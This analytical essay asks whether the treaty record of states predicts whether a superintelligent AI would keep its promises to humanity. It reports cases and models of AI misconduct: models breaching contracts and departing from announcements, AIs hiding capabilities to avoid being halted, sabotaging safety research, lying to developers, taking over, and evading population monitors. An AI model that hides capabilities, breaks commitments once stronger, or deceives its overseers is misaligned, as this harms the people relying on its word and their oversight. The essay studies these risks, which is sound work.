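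A common way to extend a trend in a percentage is to draw a straight line in log-odds, which keeps the prediction between 0 and 100%. The odds of compliance are 3 to 1 at equal power and about 1.86 to 1 at a hundred to one, so each hundredfold increase in the power ratio multiplies the odds by about 0.62. A million to one is three such increases, which brings the odds to about 0.71 to 1, or 42%. If g is the power ratio and r the compliance rate, the line is

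ln(r / (1 − r)) = 1.10 − 0.24 log₁₀ g.

But compliance might stop falling at a hundred to one, perhaps because strong states value a reputation for order whatever the size of their partner. It would then still be 65% at a million to one. Or compliance might follow the line until the weaker side has no leverage left, which we put at a thousand to one in the table, and then collapse.

| Power ratio | Straight line | Plateau | Threshold |
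|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 to 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 100 to 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 53% | 65% | Near 0% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 42% | 65% | Near 0% |

The three curves are identical up to a hundred to one, so we couldn't find out which is right by studying more treaties in that range. Even if we were sure the straight line was right, its prediction would be very uncertain. The predicted rate at a million to one would be 27% if the true rate at a hundred to one were 60% instead of 65%, and 59% if it were 70%.

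The power ratio is also a doubtful choice for the horizontal axis. We can compare two states' armies or economies, but it isn't clear what would make an AI a million times as strong as humanity rather than a thousand times. And if Mohseni is right, the power ratio matters only through its effect on leverage, so two pairs of parties with the same ratio could have very different compliance rates.

Finally, a curve like this uses a single power ratio for each agreement, but the commitment problem involves both the ratio at signing and the ratio when the promise comes due. These are presumably similar for most pairs of states. But an AI might begin weaker than humanity and end a million times stronger, and the treaty record contains no comparable reversal.

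### Do weak states ever run out of leverage?

The threshold curve is the most worrying, but we would have some reason to reject it if many states in the record had crossed the threshold and their stronger partners had still kept their promises.

Most very weak states have probably stayed on the safe side. Fearon mentions that small states or groups, such as Finland and the Chechens, sometimes fight wars they expect to lose against a much larger opponent to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. Such resistance inflicts losses on the conqueror, which in Mohseni's terms keeps γ above zero. A weak state can also sell minerals, labour or the use of a port, which keeps the stronger state's θ below 1, or it can find an ally that wants to stop the stronger state from expanding. A strong state's leaders and voters are people who may feel some obligation to the people on the other side, so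 its α may also be above zero.

These examples are not a measurement. They show that weak parties sometimes resist despite heavy losses, but not that they always can, and colonial treaties may include cases where they could not. The record may contain few such cases because a state that has lost all its leverage may soon lose its independence and stop signing treaties. The weak states we can still observe are therefore disproportionately those that could still make themselves useful or dangerous.

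Horses are a useful comparison, although people had no agreements with them. For thousands of years, people were far more capable than horses and still kept large numbers of them because they needed the horses' labor. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Someone who had studied the relationship only up to 1900 could have concluded that an enormous gap in capability was safe for the weaker side.

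Some people could also lose their leverage over an AI before others do. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply what an AI needs, they bid against one another until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. In one of his examples, the 5% of people who control such a resource stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. For the other 95% to be better off, the AI's degree of care has to be 0.81 when θ is only 0.5. The gap depends on his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. Still, an AI could keep its promise to a few people long after it had stopped keeping its promise to everyone else.

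### Collecting before the gap opens

If an AI's promises become unreliable once it is powerful, people could try to get as much as possible of what it promised before then. Redwood Research proposes deals with early misaligned AIs, which it defines as having at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by themselves or through successors. In its fictional scenario, an AI in March 2028 is too weak to seize power and occasionally sabotages safety research instead. A more capable successor, deployed that December, eventually takes over. Redwood Research thinks a deal with the first AI could have prevented the takeover.

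The AI would do its part first. It might demonstrate its own misalignment, report security flaws, stop sabotaging research or explain how AI systems could secretly signal to one another. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation that served the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had cooperated. This reverses the order of the running example, so the commitment problem is mainly on the human side, and the AI has to judge whether people will eventually pay.

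An early AI may also not be a rising party in Fearon's sense. It expects its developer to replace it with a stronger system, and if that system has different goals, the early AI will lose influence along with humanity. It would then have good reason to help people against its successor. This argument fails if the successor shares the early AI's goals or if the early AI can shape the successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could reliably shape that training in secret, since the AI's own developers had more freedom to experiment and still failed to give it the goals they wanted. But Redwood expects an AI's prospects of gaining power to improve drastically once AI systems can do all the research needed to build their successors.

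How much people can get from an AI under an agreement depends on how easily they can check its work. Engineers can usually tell within days whether a reported security flaw is real, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI is holding back its best research ideas. Redwood Research proposes settling such questions years later, using more advanced AIs and stored records of the early system's work. The prospect of payment would give the AI a reason to want people to stay in control, but it would deter cheating only if the AI thought that they were reasonably likely to do so and that later investigators would catch any cheating.

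People would also need to know how much time they had. In another of Mohseni's models, people halt any AI they know to be highly capable, so every highly capable AI hides its abilities if it would lose less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. This applies even to AIs whose goals match people's. A developer might therefore offer its AI a deal meant for a weak system when the AI is already strong. Mohseni recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because that rule gives capable AIs a reason to hide.

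Interstate rates are a closer comparison for these early exchanges, since each side can still hurt the other and has something it wants. But people can't collect early on the promise in the running example. An AI can hand over research this year, but not the restraint it will owe in fifty years. Suppose an AI delivers 75% of what it owes before the gap opens and 5% afterward. If nine-tenths of a deal's value is due before the gap opens, people receive 68% of what the AI promised. If only a tenth is, they receive 12%. A promise to leave humanity its share indefinitely is closer to the second case, unless people use what they collect early to build something that can still hold the AI to its word later.

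## Do interstate rates set an upper bound?

States answer to voters at home and to rivals abroad, and they still break a good share of their promises. A superintelligence might answer to nobody, so it is tempting to conclude that it would do worse. Written out, the argument is:

1. States keep their agreements at rate r.
2. Every condition that helps states comply is weaker or absent for a superintelligence.
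3. Removing such a condition never raises compliance.
4. Nothing else about a superintelligence raises its compliance.
5. So a superintelligence keeps its agreements at a rate of at most r.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people keep promises partly out of honour and partly because doing so benefits them, and that a superintelligence would have neither reason.

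### Honour and self-interest

People sometimes keep a promise even after the other side has done its part and can do nothing more for them. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by evolution. A reputation for keeping promises was useful to our ancestors, but the benefits came much later. This made it hard for people to evolve a tendency to keep only the promises that mattered to their reputation, so they evolved a general distaste for lying and cheating instead.

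On this account, human honour is a shortcut that evolution happened to take. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would find the same shortcut. A capable AI could keep its word whenever that served its goals, without caring about promises for their own sake.

They expect that training an AI specifically to keep deals would, at best, give it a distorted version of that preference, much as evolution shaped our appetites to help us reproduce and we ended up eating ice cream. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but they expect that a superintelligence would not.

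Self-interest wouldn't make a superintelligence keep its promise either, they argue, because nobody could punish it and keeping the promise would use resources it could spend on its own goals. Yudkowsky makes a related point about trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He argues that Europeans would not necessarily have become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land may have been worth more to them than the labour of the people living on it.

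Yudkowsky and Soares use the broken treaties with Native Americans to show that people often fail to honour agreements when their side is much stronger. Concern for their reputation evidently didn't stop the Europeans from breaking these treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the European countries had no spotless reputation to lose, and that their leaders may have felt little about betraying strangers.

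This is the closest they come to an upper bound. If people with some sense of honour treat the powerless this way, an AI with no honour would presumably do no better. But the bound would be the compliance rate for treaties between very unequal parties, which they don't estimate and which isn't zero, since some European factions mostly kept their deals. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's notes describes how the East India Company helped Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal and soon ruled it in practice, but adds that many rulers have generously rewarded their foreign supporters.

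Their own prediction is much stronger than an upper bound. They expect a superintelligence to break its promise whatever people had agreed with it, whereas a ceiling of 75% would allow it to keep three promises out of four. Their prediction also doesn't depend on r, because it rests on how AIs develop and what a superintelligence would gain. They could make it without contradiction even if states kept 99% of their treaties. Anyone who uses the treaty record as a ceiling therefore has to defend the reconstructed argument as well.

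### Which rate is the ceiling?

Published compliance rates range from about 14 to 75%. A ceiling of 14% would mean the AI will probably break its promise, but we would learn very little from a ceiling of 75%. A cautious person might choose the highest rate, since setting an upper bound too high does no harm.

Even the highest published rate could be too low, however, because the alliances tested in war may be less reliable than the rest, as Storm explains. The argument for an upper bound needs the true rate, but the data provide only the observed one. Suppose states would keep 85% of their commitments but the observed rate is 70%. An AI that kept 80% would exceed the supposed upper bound of 70% despite being less reliable than states.

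Interstate compliance rates can set an upper bound only if the states' promises were also about as hard to keep as the AI's. Rates that include many promises to fight may set the bound too low, because the AI's promise to leave humanity's share alone may be easier to keep.

States also promise less when they would suffer more for breaking their word. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue that democratic leaders face heavy penalties for breaking commitments and so take care to make ones they can keep. In treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely to promise consultation instead of fighting, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit when members had to join a war. An AI that expected no penalty would have less reason to be careful and might promise whatever people asked. This supports the upper bound, because states' good record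 comes partly from a caution that such an AI would lack.

Whether compliance is counted by turn or by contract can matter even more. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) had AI models carry out simulated catering contracts as either the customer or the supplier. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the customer and the supplier was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it, the model met its obligations on 83% of turns but broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. Its compliance rate was higher than any published estimate for states when counted by turn, but lower than all of them when counted by contract.

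### Are the supports really gone?

A superintelligence would probably have at least some of the conditions that help states comply. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that incentives could restrain even a misaligned AI that is stronger than humans, but only if the AI wants something that people produce. A superintelligence might also be more patient than any government, and patience supports compliance when breaking an agreement would bring a lasting loss.

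Some of the conditions an AI would lack may never have done much to make states comply. Research reported by IGCC attributes alliance reliability to strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege, not to domestic institutions. If that is right, lacking a legislature or voters would make an AI little less reliable. The rate for states could still be an upper bound, since removing a condition that has no effect wouldn't change compliance, but we should expect a smaller drop below it.

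Experiments with current AI models suggest that compliance depends partly on enforcement. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games when instructed only to maximise their own utility. Making the contracts easier to keep didn't reduce the breaches. When the instructions also prohibited defection or described incentives such as repeated dealings, the models defected in 2.8% to 13.1% of games.

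The effect of repeated dealings fits the upper-bound argument because it suggests that compliance falls when a support is missing. The effect of the prohibition fits less well. States have no close equivalent to a sentence telling a model not to defect, which is different from a court or a threat of retaliation. The prohibition may therefore be a counterexample to the claim that nothing other than such supports raises an AI's compliance. But it would help only with a superintelligence that still followed its developers' instructions, and one that did so reliably might not need a treaty.

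Other experiments remove enforcement entirely. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models through one-shot games in which each model publicly announced an action and could then privately choose another without penalty. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 29% to 68%. These were weak promises, because the researchers assigned the announcements and told the models to maximise their payouts. A model could reasonably have treated the announcement as part of the game rather than as its own commitment.

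*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one repeated game and depart from almost every announcement in another. So even a single existing model has no one compliance rate to compare with r, and an upper bound that held in one setting could fail in another.

### Can losing a support raise compliance?

The claim that removing a support never raises compliance is a monotonicity claim. It could be false, because the same condition can make compliance more likely in one way and less likely in another. Calling a condition a support therefore doesn't make the claim true by definition.

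People's power to shut an AI down deters it from cheating, but Salib and Goldstein argue that it also gives the AI a reason to disable people before they can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that while people have this power, the AI strikes first in 30% of cases and breaks its promise for gain in another 5%, so it complies in 65%. Without the threat of shutdown, it would no longer need to strike first, but it would break its promise for gain more often. If it did so in 20% of cases, compliance would rise to 80%. If it did so in 60%, compliance would fall to 40%.

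The second outcome seems more likely for an AI that is indifferent to people and wants all the resources it can get. But this is a judgment about the AI's aims, which monotonicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

It is also unclear whether greater capability makes AIs less cooperative when nobody enforces the rules. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, describes two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, AI agents shared a resource such as a fishery. Weaker models took too much and destroyed it within a few rounds, and only the most capable models kept cooperating. In the other, agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and a group that didn't. Models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents running on the older GPT-4o joined the group that punished free-riders and cooperated. Neither experiment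 tested whether an AI would keep a promise after becoming far stronger than everyone else, so they don't show whether compliance would rise or fall at that point.

### What if an AI lacks the causes of breach?

Even if an AI lacks some of the supports that help states comply, and losing them never makes compliance more likely, interstate rates might not set an upper bound. States also break promises through internal breakdowns that a unified AI might avoid. For instance, some breaches of colonial treaties may have happened because a distant government couldn't restrain its own settlers.

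We can see how this affects the bound by adding up the influences on compliance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Let b be a baseline that states and the AI share, e the amount by which enforcement helps states, and d the amount by which internal breakdown hurts them. If the effects simply add, then

ln(r / (1 − r)) = b + e − d.

Suppose the observed compliance rate is 73%, a log-odds of 1.0, and the AI faces neither enforcement nor internal breakdown. Its log-odds of compliance are then b. The table shows two hypothetical ways to get the 73% rate.

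| | Baseline (b) | Enforcement (e) | Internal breakdown (d) | Rate for states | Rate for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement matters more | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 73% | 65% |
| Breakdown matters more | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 73% | 83% |

In the first row the AI is less reliable than states, and in the second it is more reliable. We can't tell from the observed rate which row is right, because the rate depends only on the total, b + e − d. Studying more treaties would make the 73% figure more precise, but it wouldn't give us separate values for b, e and d.

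Monotonicity holds in both rows. If states in the second row lost enforcement but kept their internal problems, their compliance would fall from 73% to 50%. The AI complies more often only because it also doesn't have those problems. So the upper bound holds only if, in addition to monotonicity, enforcement helps states at least as much as internal breakdown hurts them (e ≥ d).

Leeds found that states were more likely to break their wartime commitments when their policymaking institutions had changed since signing. This suggests that d is above zero but doesn't show whether it is larger than e. For the promise in the running example, d may be fairly small, because a state needs little administrative capacity to refrain from taking something. An AI made up of many copies and variants could also have breakdowns of its own. Both points make the first row more plausible for this promise than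 for, say, a promise to cut pollution.

### How much honour would an AI have to lack?

The calculation so far gives the AI the same baseline as states. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that this baseline includes the honour of the people who run states. If its absence lowers the AI's log-odds by h, the AI's total is b − h, and the upper bound holds whenever

e + h ≥ d.

In the second row of the table, an h of only 0.6 is enough to bring the AI from 83% back down to 73%, so even a modest version of the honour argument could preserve the upper bound. But making breach nearly certain, with only a 1% chance of compliance, would take an h of about 6.2, which means dividing the AI's odds of keeping the promise by almost 500.

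*Honorable AI*, an online essay, gives a reason to think h could be small for some AIs. It considers a deal that would let a human-level AI make itself far more capable. In return, the AI would prevent anyone else from building such an AI for a thousand years and leave humanity half the universe. The essay argues that two fairly natural traits would be enough to make the AI keep this promise: it never lies, and it can turn itself into an agent that will do what it has decided to do.

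An AI with both traits can't accept the deal while planning to cheat, because that would be a lie. If it prefers the deal to staying confined, it will commit itself to the terms and then accept. It doesn't need to share human values or care much about people, so the argument doesn't depend on the same feelings having evolved twice.

The essay's author thinks some humans would keep such a promise even to strange aliens, and treats this as crucial to the plan. But the author also has serious doubts. Most people probably wouldn't keep the promise, and a commitment that survives a million years of learning is much harder to make than an honest statement. It also isn't clear how to build an honourable AI or recognise one, and a dishonourable AI would accept the deal too.

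This is a good answer to the claim that honour could only be a quirk of human evolution, but a weaker one to a prediction about the AI that people will build. The same is true of the argument in a blog post, *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). The post accepts a significant chance of extinction but doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, partly because people might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. An AI designed this way might keep its agreements more reliably than any state, but the possibility of building one doesn't tell us how likely developers are to succeed.

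The higher the ceiling r, the more likely developers must be to build an honourable superintelligence for the AI's overall rate to exceed it. Suppose an honourable superintelligence would keep its promise 99% of the time and any other kind never would. The chance that developers build the honourable kind would then have to be just over 75% to exceed a ceiling of 74.5%, but only just over 14% to exceed a ceiling of 13.95%. Someone who thinks developers have a one-in-four chance of success should therefore accept the higher ceiling and reject the lower one. Both judgments rest on a view about AI development that treaty data can't provide.

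## Do interstate rates set a lower bound?

States sometimes break agreements without ever meaning to cheat. Defending an ally may cost thousands of lives, a war may take the government by surprise, or a new government may have undone the old one's preparations. A superintelligence might have fewer of these troubles, so one could argue that it would keep its agreements at least as often as states do:

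1. States break agreements mainly because keeping them is costly, because events surprise them, or because their institutions fail.
2. Each of these causes is weaker for a superintelligence.
3. Weakening a cause of breach never lowers compliance.
4. So a superintelligence keeps its agreements at a rate of at least r.

This argument is a reconstruction, though parts of it have been published. Chayes and Chayes traced most breaches to ambiguity, incapacity and delay, and Leeds linked wartime violations to changes in a state's power and institutions. Writers on AI have separately argued that leaving people alone would take an AI few resources and that developers can train AIs to follow rules. None of these writers concludes that treaty compliance rates set a lower bound for an AI.

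The conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant step 3, which is another monotonicity assumption. Employees miss work mainly because of illness, late trains and sick children. An employee who is healthy, has no children and lives next door to the office has none of these problems, but may still stop coming to work after winning the lottery. Similarly, a superintelligence could lack every common cause of breach among states and still break its agreements for a reason of its own, such as being able to take everything without punishment.

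### Is humanity's share cheap to leave alone?

People need very little compared with what a superintelligence could command. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave people all of the Earth's sunlight and give up only a tiny share of its resources. The share is this small only if the AI has promised a fixed quantity, such as the Earth. If it has promised a tenth of all resources, keeping the promise means giving up a tenth of everything however far it expands.

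Barnett (2024) makes a related argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. The post mainly concerns AIs that aren't yet far more capable than people, and recommends giving them legal rights so that they can pursue their goals openly. In a later comment, he argues that as people lose influence over the long run, AIs would find it easier to harm them but would gain less by doing so, because people would seldom be in the way. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never threaten anyone else's goals.

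The comparison is less comforting than Barnett suggests. Hunter-gatherers once lived across most of the habitable world, and farmers displaced many of them because they wanted the land. Barnett anticipates a similar objection about wild animals, which people kill without ill will when they clear forests. He expects AIs to treat people better than people treat animals, because people can negotiate and might upgrade themselves to keep up with AIs. He also thinks AIs might support norms that protect the weak, since newer AIs could surpass them too.

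Being able to negotiate is useful only to people who have something to offer. A norm of keeping agreements with weaker parties gives an AI a better reason to keep its own, but only if it expects stronger AIs to overtake it and to treat it as it treated people. A superintelligence that designed its own successors might not expect either.

Barnett thinks people could secure "a comfortable retirement", though he says he hasn't fully defended even this. He isn't predicting that AIs will keep their promises. An AI that promised people a tenth of all resources and left them a thousandth would have broken its promise, even though they might be very comfortable.

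### When a small cost is still too much

Mohseni agrees that growth shrinks the share of resources needed to satisfy people, but replies that this gives an AI that doesn't care about them no reason to do so. If it needs nothing from people and they can't hurt it, it still loses some output for every unit of resources it leaves them.

Suppose an AI controls resources that yield a million units of output, and it has promised people one of those units. Let B be what it gains by keeping its word, including any punishment it avoids.

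- If it keeps the promise, it gets 999,999 + B.
- If it breaks the promise, it gets 1,000,000.

The AI keeps the promise only if B is greater than 1. If B is 0.5, it breaks the promise even when keeping it would take only a millionth of its output. Doubling its output would halve that share, but B would still be 0.5, so the AI would still break the promise.

B can include care for people as well as fear of them. Care is also where it helps most that the AI gives up little by keeping the promise, since an AI that valued people's welfare at only 2 units would keep it. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes a similar distinction, finding it plausible that a powerful, unified agent with no care at all for people would try to take control, but thinking the outcome is hard to predict if the agent is less unified or cares somewhat about people.

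The calculation assumes that the AI values its millionth unit as much as its first, which isn't true of an AI with a satiable goal. If such an AI wants 900,000 units of output and has no use for more, it gains nothing by breaking the promise, so any positive B is enough to make the promise worth keeping. In an intermediate case, the AI's payoff is the natural logarithm of its output. Giving up the millionth unit then lowers its payoff by only about 0.000001, so a benefit of 0.00001 would be enough.

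Growth in the productivity of human-held resources can reduce the care an AI needs. If that productivity always matched the AI's capability as it grew (s = κ), the degree of care that Mohseni's formula requires, κ/(κ + u′), would level off at about 0.73 instead of approaching 1. If productivity were always a hundredth of the AI's capability, the required care would level off at about 0.996. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep pace with capability forever, because technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far.

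Even a satiable AI might take humanity's share as a precaution. If taking the Earth would raise its confidence of reaching its goal from 99.9% to 99.99%, it would have a small reason to take it. Letting people govern themselves could seem riskier to it than letting them have resources, since they could then build a rival AI.

Mohseni has a result that bears on this. He agrees with Barnett that an AI with a bounded goal has little reason to harm people who want only to consume. But if people also want to be able to correct the AI, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power needs a degree of care of at least

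ρg / (ρg + c),

where c is the weight people put on control, ρ is the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and g is how fully the AI would otherwise achieve its goal, from 0 to 1. With c at 0.5 and g at 1, the minimum is about 0.17 if people would correct it 10% of the time, but 0.64 if they would do so 90% of the time. The more effective people's control is, the more the AI has to care about them to accept it. Governing oneself isn't the same as governing an AI, but a people free to build a rival could threaten its goal in a similar way.

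An AI might keep its agreement because doing so would take little from it. This argument is fairly strong for a promise of modest resources from an AI whose wants can be fully satisfied. It is weak for the promise to let humans govern themselves, and for an AI that always has a use for more resources.

### Training an AI to keep its word

Developers can try to train an AI to be honest, which nobody can do with a state. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and it directly shapes their training. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but it wants Claude to meet "high standards of honesty" and treats honesty as a nearly absolute rule. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which defines how it wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

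These documents describe what developers want, not how often they get it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, which is about developers being honest with AIs, also says there is a significant chance that models will develop goals their developers didn't directly choose.

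Honesty is also a narrower trait than promise-keeping. An AI that says it will leave people a tenth of all resources is honest if it intends to at the time. If it changes its mind a century later and says so, it hasn't lied, but people still lose their tenth. This is why *Honorable AI* also requires an AI that can bind itself to its decisions.

Exceptions to an AI's honesty can also make its agreements unreliable. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he treats honesty as a hard constraint in his own life, with rare exceptions such as the board game Diplomacy, where the players have agreed that lying is allowed. An AI with the same code might decide that bargaining with people who could shut it down is a similar exception.

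*Treaty-Following AI* proposes training AI agents to carry out their principals' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If two states agreed not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, for instance, their agents would refuse an order to do so. The article presents the idea as promising but not yet shown to be technically and legally feasible. As a partial precedent, it mentions Defense Llama, a model that Scale AI has marketed as trained on data including the norms of international humanitarian law.

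The proposal covers AI agents that states deploy. The states remain the parties to the treaty, and the agents have no legal duties of their own. If the proposal worked, it would directly raise r, because governments could no longer use their own agents to cheat. That would make the lower bound harder to satisfy, since the AI would have to match a better record.

One could extend the idea to a superintelligence that checked all its own plans against the text of its agreement with people. But this is harder to build, because the superintelligence would have to refuse something it wanted, whereas an agent with no aims of its own gives up nothing when it refuses an order.

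### Would the training survive a large rise in capability?

There is a reasonable case that a superintelligent AI would keep its agreements with humans. An AI that understands why promises matter can apply that understanding in situations that its developers never imagined and that a list of rules would not cover. Greater capability should also make it better at passing its commitments on to its successors.

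When GPT-4 was among the leading models, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* predicted that alignment would probably be "somewhat easy". Barnett thought GPT-4 was already more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans. That was a fair observation, but people could switch GPT-4 off. Like other early good conduct, its behavior is weak evidence of how a system would act if people couldn't switch it off.

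Critics worry that a more capable AI will be better at reasoning its way out of its commitments. In a discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter imagines Anthropic catching Claude in a lie. Claude explains that it thought the company was increasing the risk of catastrophe and saw no hope of persuading anyone in time. Some staff accept this, so the company doesn't treat the lie as the warning sign it should. The commenter thinks that if a model were trained simply to obey, people could more easily agree that it had crossed a line. Mowshowitz has a similar concern about OpenAI's rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. He thinks the system only works if models follow the spirit of their instructions, but that this has unfortunate implications once they are capable enough. His example is Isaac Asimov's imagined future, in which robots reason from a law against harming humans to a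 duty to manage human history.

Training may also teach an AI to care about the wrong thing from the start, since developers can reward only what they can measure. Mohseni considers an AI that cares about a proxy for human welfare. If its nominal degree of care is 0.9 and the proxy captures half of any change in welfare, the AI bargains as if its degree of care were 0.82. If the proxy captures only a tenth, the figure is 0.47.

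Even if the training works on one AI, it may not last in a population of them. In another of Mohseni's models, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so those that leave people a share grow more slowly than those that leave nothing. The generous variants hold their ground only if

σq > x,

where x is the share they leave, q is the chance that monitors detect a variant that leaves nothing, and σ is the fraction of its resources that they then remove. Suppose x is 0.1 and σ is 0.5. Monitors have to catch more than 20% of the offenders. If they catch 30% but are themselves drawn from the AI population, their detection rate falls as offenders spread among them, and the offenders take over once they exceed a third of the population.

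A promise is easier to enforce when keeping it takes few resources. If the generous variants leave people only a millionth of their resources, monitors have to catch just over two offenders in a million. So an AI population might keep a promise this small for a very long time, as long as somebody keeps monitoring it.

An AI with better reasoning could work out what its promise requires in a new situation, as the optimists say, or find an excuse for ignoring it, as the critics say. Its choice depends on whether it wants to keep the promise, and we can't infer that from its intelligence.

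### What better prediction does to compliance

Governments sign agreements without knowing what will happen over the next decade. A superintelligence would probably foresee much more, so it could avoid promising what it couldn't deliver and prepare for events that a state wouldn't be ready for. This is the most convincing part of the lower-bound argument, although it matters less for a promise to leave people alone, which is hard to break by accident.

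The same foresight would help an AI that wanted to cheat. When drafting an agreement, it could see which clause would later let it escape an obligation. *Treaty-Following AI* lists loopholes among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, because AI agents might exploit them with or without orders from their governments. A superintelligence could also tell better than any state when a breach would go unpunished.

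Suppose a promise applies on 100 occasions. States break it by accident on 15 of them and could safely cheat on 20 others, but they notice and take only 5 of those chances, so they keep the promise 80 times. A superintelligence that has no accidents but notices and takes all 20 safe chances also keeps it 80 times. If states broke a second promise by accident only twice, with the same safe chances to cheat, they would keep it 93 times and the AI would still keep it only 80. If the AI didn't want to cheat, it would keep either promise every time.

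Barnett and Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argued about this in the comments on Barnett's post. Byrnes thinks a competent AI that wants something others don't want it to have will keep looking for ways to get it. He imagines an AI that could double its wealth by releasing a pathogen that kills the people it has a contract with, at a 40% risk of being caught. Even if it would lose everything if caught, it would have 1.2 times its present wealth on average. Better planning would lower the risk of being caught.

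Barnett replies that people seldom plot such things because plots usually fail, and that societies change their rules when cheating starts to work. For example, he says schools might respond to students using ChatGPT to do their schoolwork by making them work under supervision. Byrnes thinks most people never consider such plots, because they care about how they look to those they respect. He doubts that police, courts and armies would stay honest if 99% of people lacked that motive.

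Barnett is right that rules can make cheating unprofitable, and that this works even on people who aren't especially honest. But a school can move its exams into a supervised room because the teachers still control the room. Rules that people write for a superintelligence would have to hold even after it became better than they are at finding loopholes.

### The missing premise

The lower bound does become valid with one more premise. As before, let v be the chance that a party able to keep its promise decides not to. If a superintelligence is always able to comply, its compliance rate is 1 − v, and p ≥ r holds exactly when

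v ≤ 1 − r.

For the interstate compliance rate r to be a lower bound, the AI must deliberately break its promises no more often than states break theirs for all reasons combined. If r is 74.5%, the AI could choose to cheat on up to 25.5% of occasions and still meet this condition. If r is 13.95%, it could cheat on up to 86%, so the lower bound would be of little use.

The original argument gives no reason to accept this premise. Evidence that a superintelligence would have fewer accidents and stronger institutions does not bear on v. A defense of the premise has to show that the AI would still have enough motive to comply once it was strong enough to break its agreements. That motive could come from a penalty that outweighs what the AI gives up by keeping its promise, a goal that can be fully satisfied combined with a small benefit from complying, or a trained commitment that lasts.

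## Do interstate rates give no informative prior?

Someone who rejects both bounds may conclude that the treaty record is irrelevant. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the alliance data describe governments, which differ from it in many of the ways that might matter. On this view, knowing the data would not improve a forecast of whether a superintelligence would keep its agreements.

The argument depends on exchangeability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called cases exchangeable if swapping them would not change the probabilities. Suppose we draw 100 balls from an urn and 75 are red. If we think the order of the draws makes no difference, that result should influence what we expect of the next ball. But if the next ball comes from an urn that somebody else filled, the result should influence us only if we think the two people filled their urns in similar ways.

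States are the first urn and a superintelligence is the second. Written out, the argument is:

1. The states' rate r should change our estimate of the AI's rate p only if we have reason to think that whatever makes r high or low would also affect p.
2. States comply because of things like future trade, fear of retaliation and bureaucratic routine.
3. We don't know which of these, if any, would work on a superintelligence.
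4. So learning r should leave our estimate of p where it was.

This argument is also a reconstruction. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the third premise when they say that AIs will probably work very differently from humans by default. But they predict that the AI would break its promise, so they don't treat the question as open.

A defender can also argue that the compliance rate seems to add nothing, whether or not we know what the AI wants and what people could do to it. If we knew, we could work out whether it would gain by cheating and wouldn't need evidence from treaties; otherwise, we couldn't tell whether its situation resembled that of states.

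The dilemma leaves out the most likely case, in which we know something about the AI's situation but not everything. Most doctors have this kind of partial knowledge about a patient, and they find survival statistics useful. They wouldn't need the statistics if they fully understood the patient's body, and they couldn't choose among them if they knew nothing about the patient.

### A problem for every account of probability

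Hájek finds a version of the reference-class problem in every account of probability that offers real guidance, which is a reason not to reject the treaty rates just because they face it too.

On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens. If the cases are "the AI keeps its promise" and "the AI breaks it", the chance that it keeps the promise is one half. If they are "keeps it", "breaks it openly" and "breaks it secretly", the chance is one third. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so we have to say what the set-up is. "A promise by a trained neural network" and "a promise by a party about to become all-powerful" may have very different tendencies. On the logical account, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence we include.

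Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probabilities should guide decisions. If subjectivists add a rule that beliefs should follow known frequencies, the problem returns because they have to say which frequencies to use.

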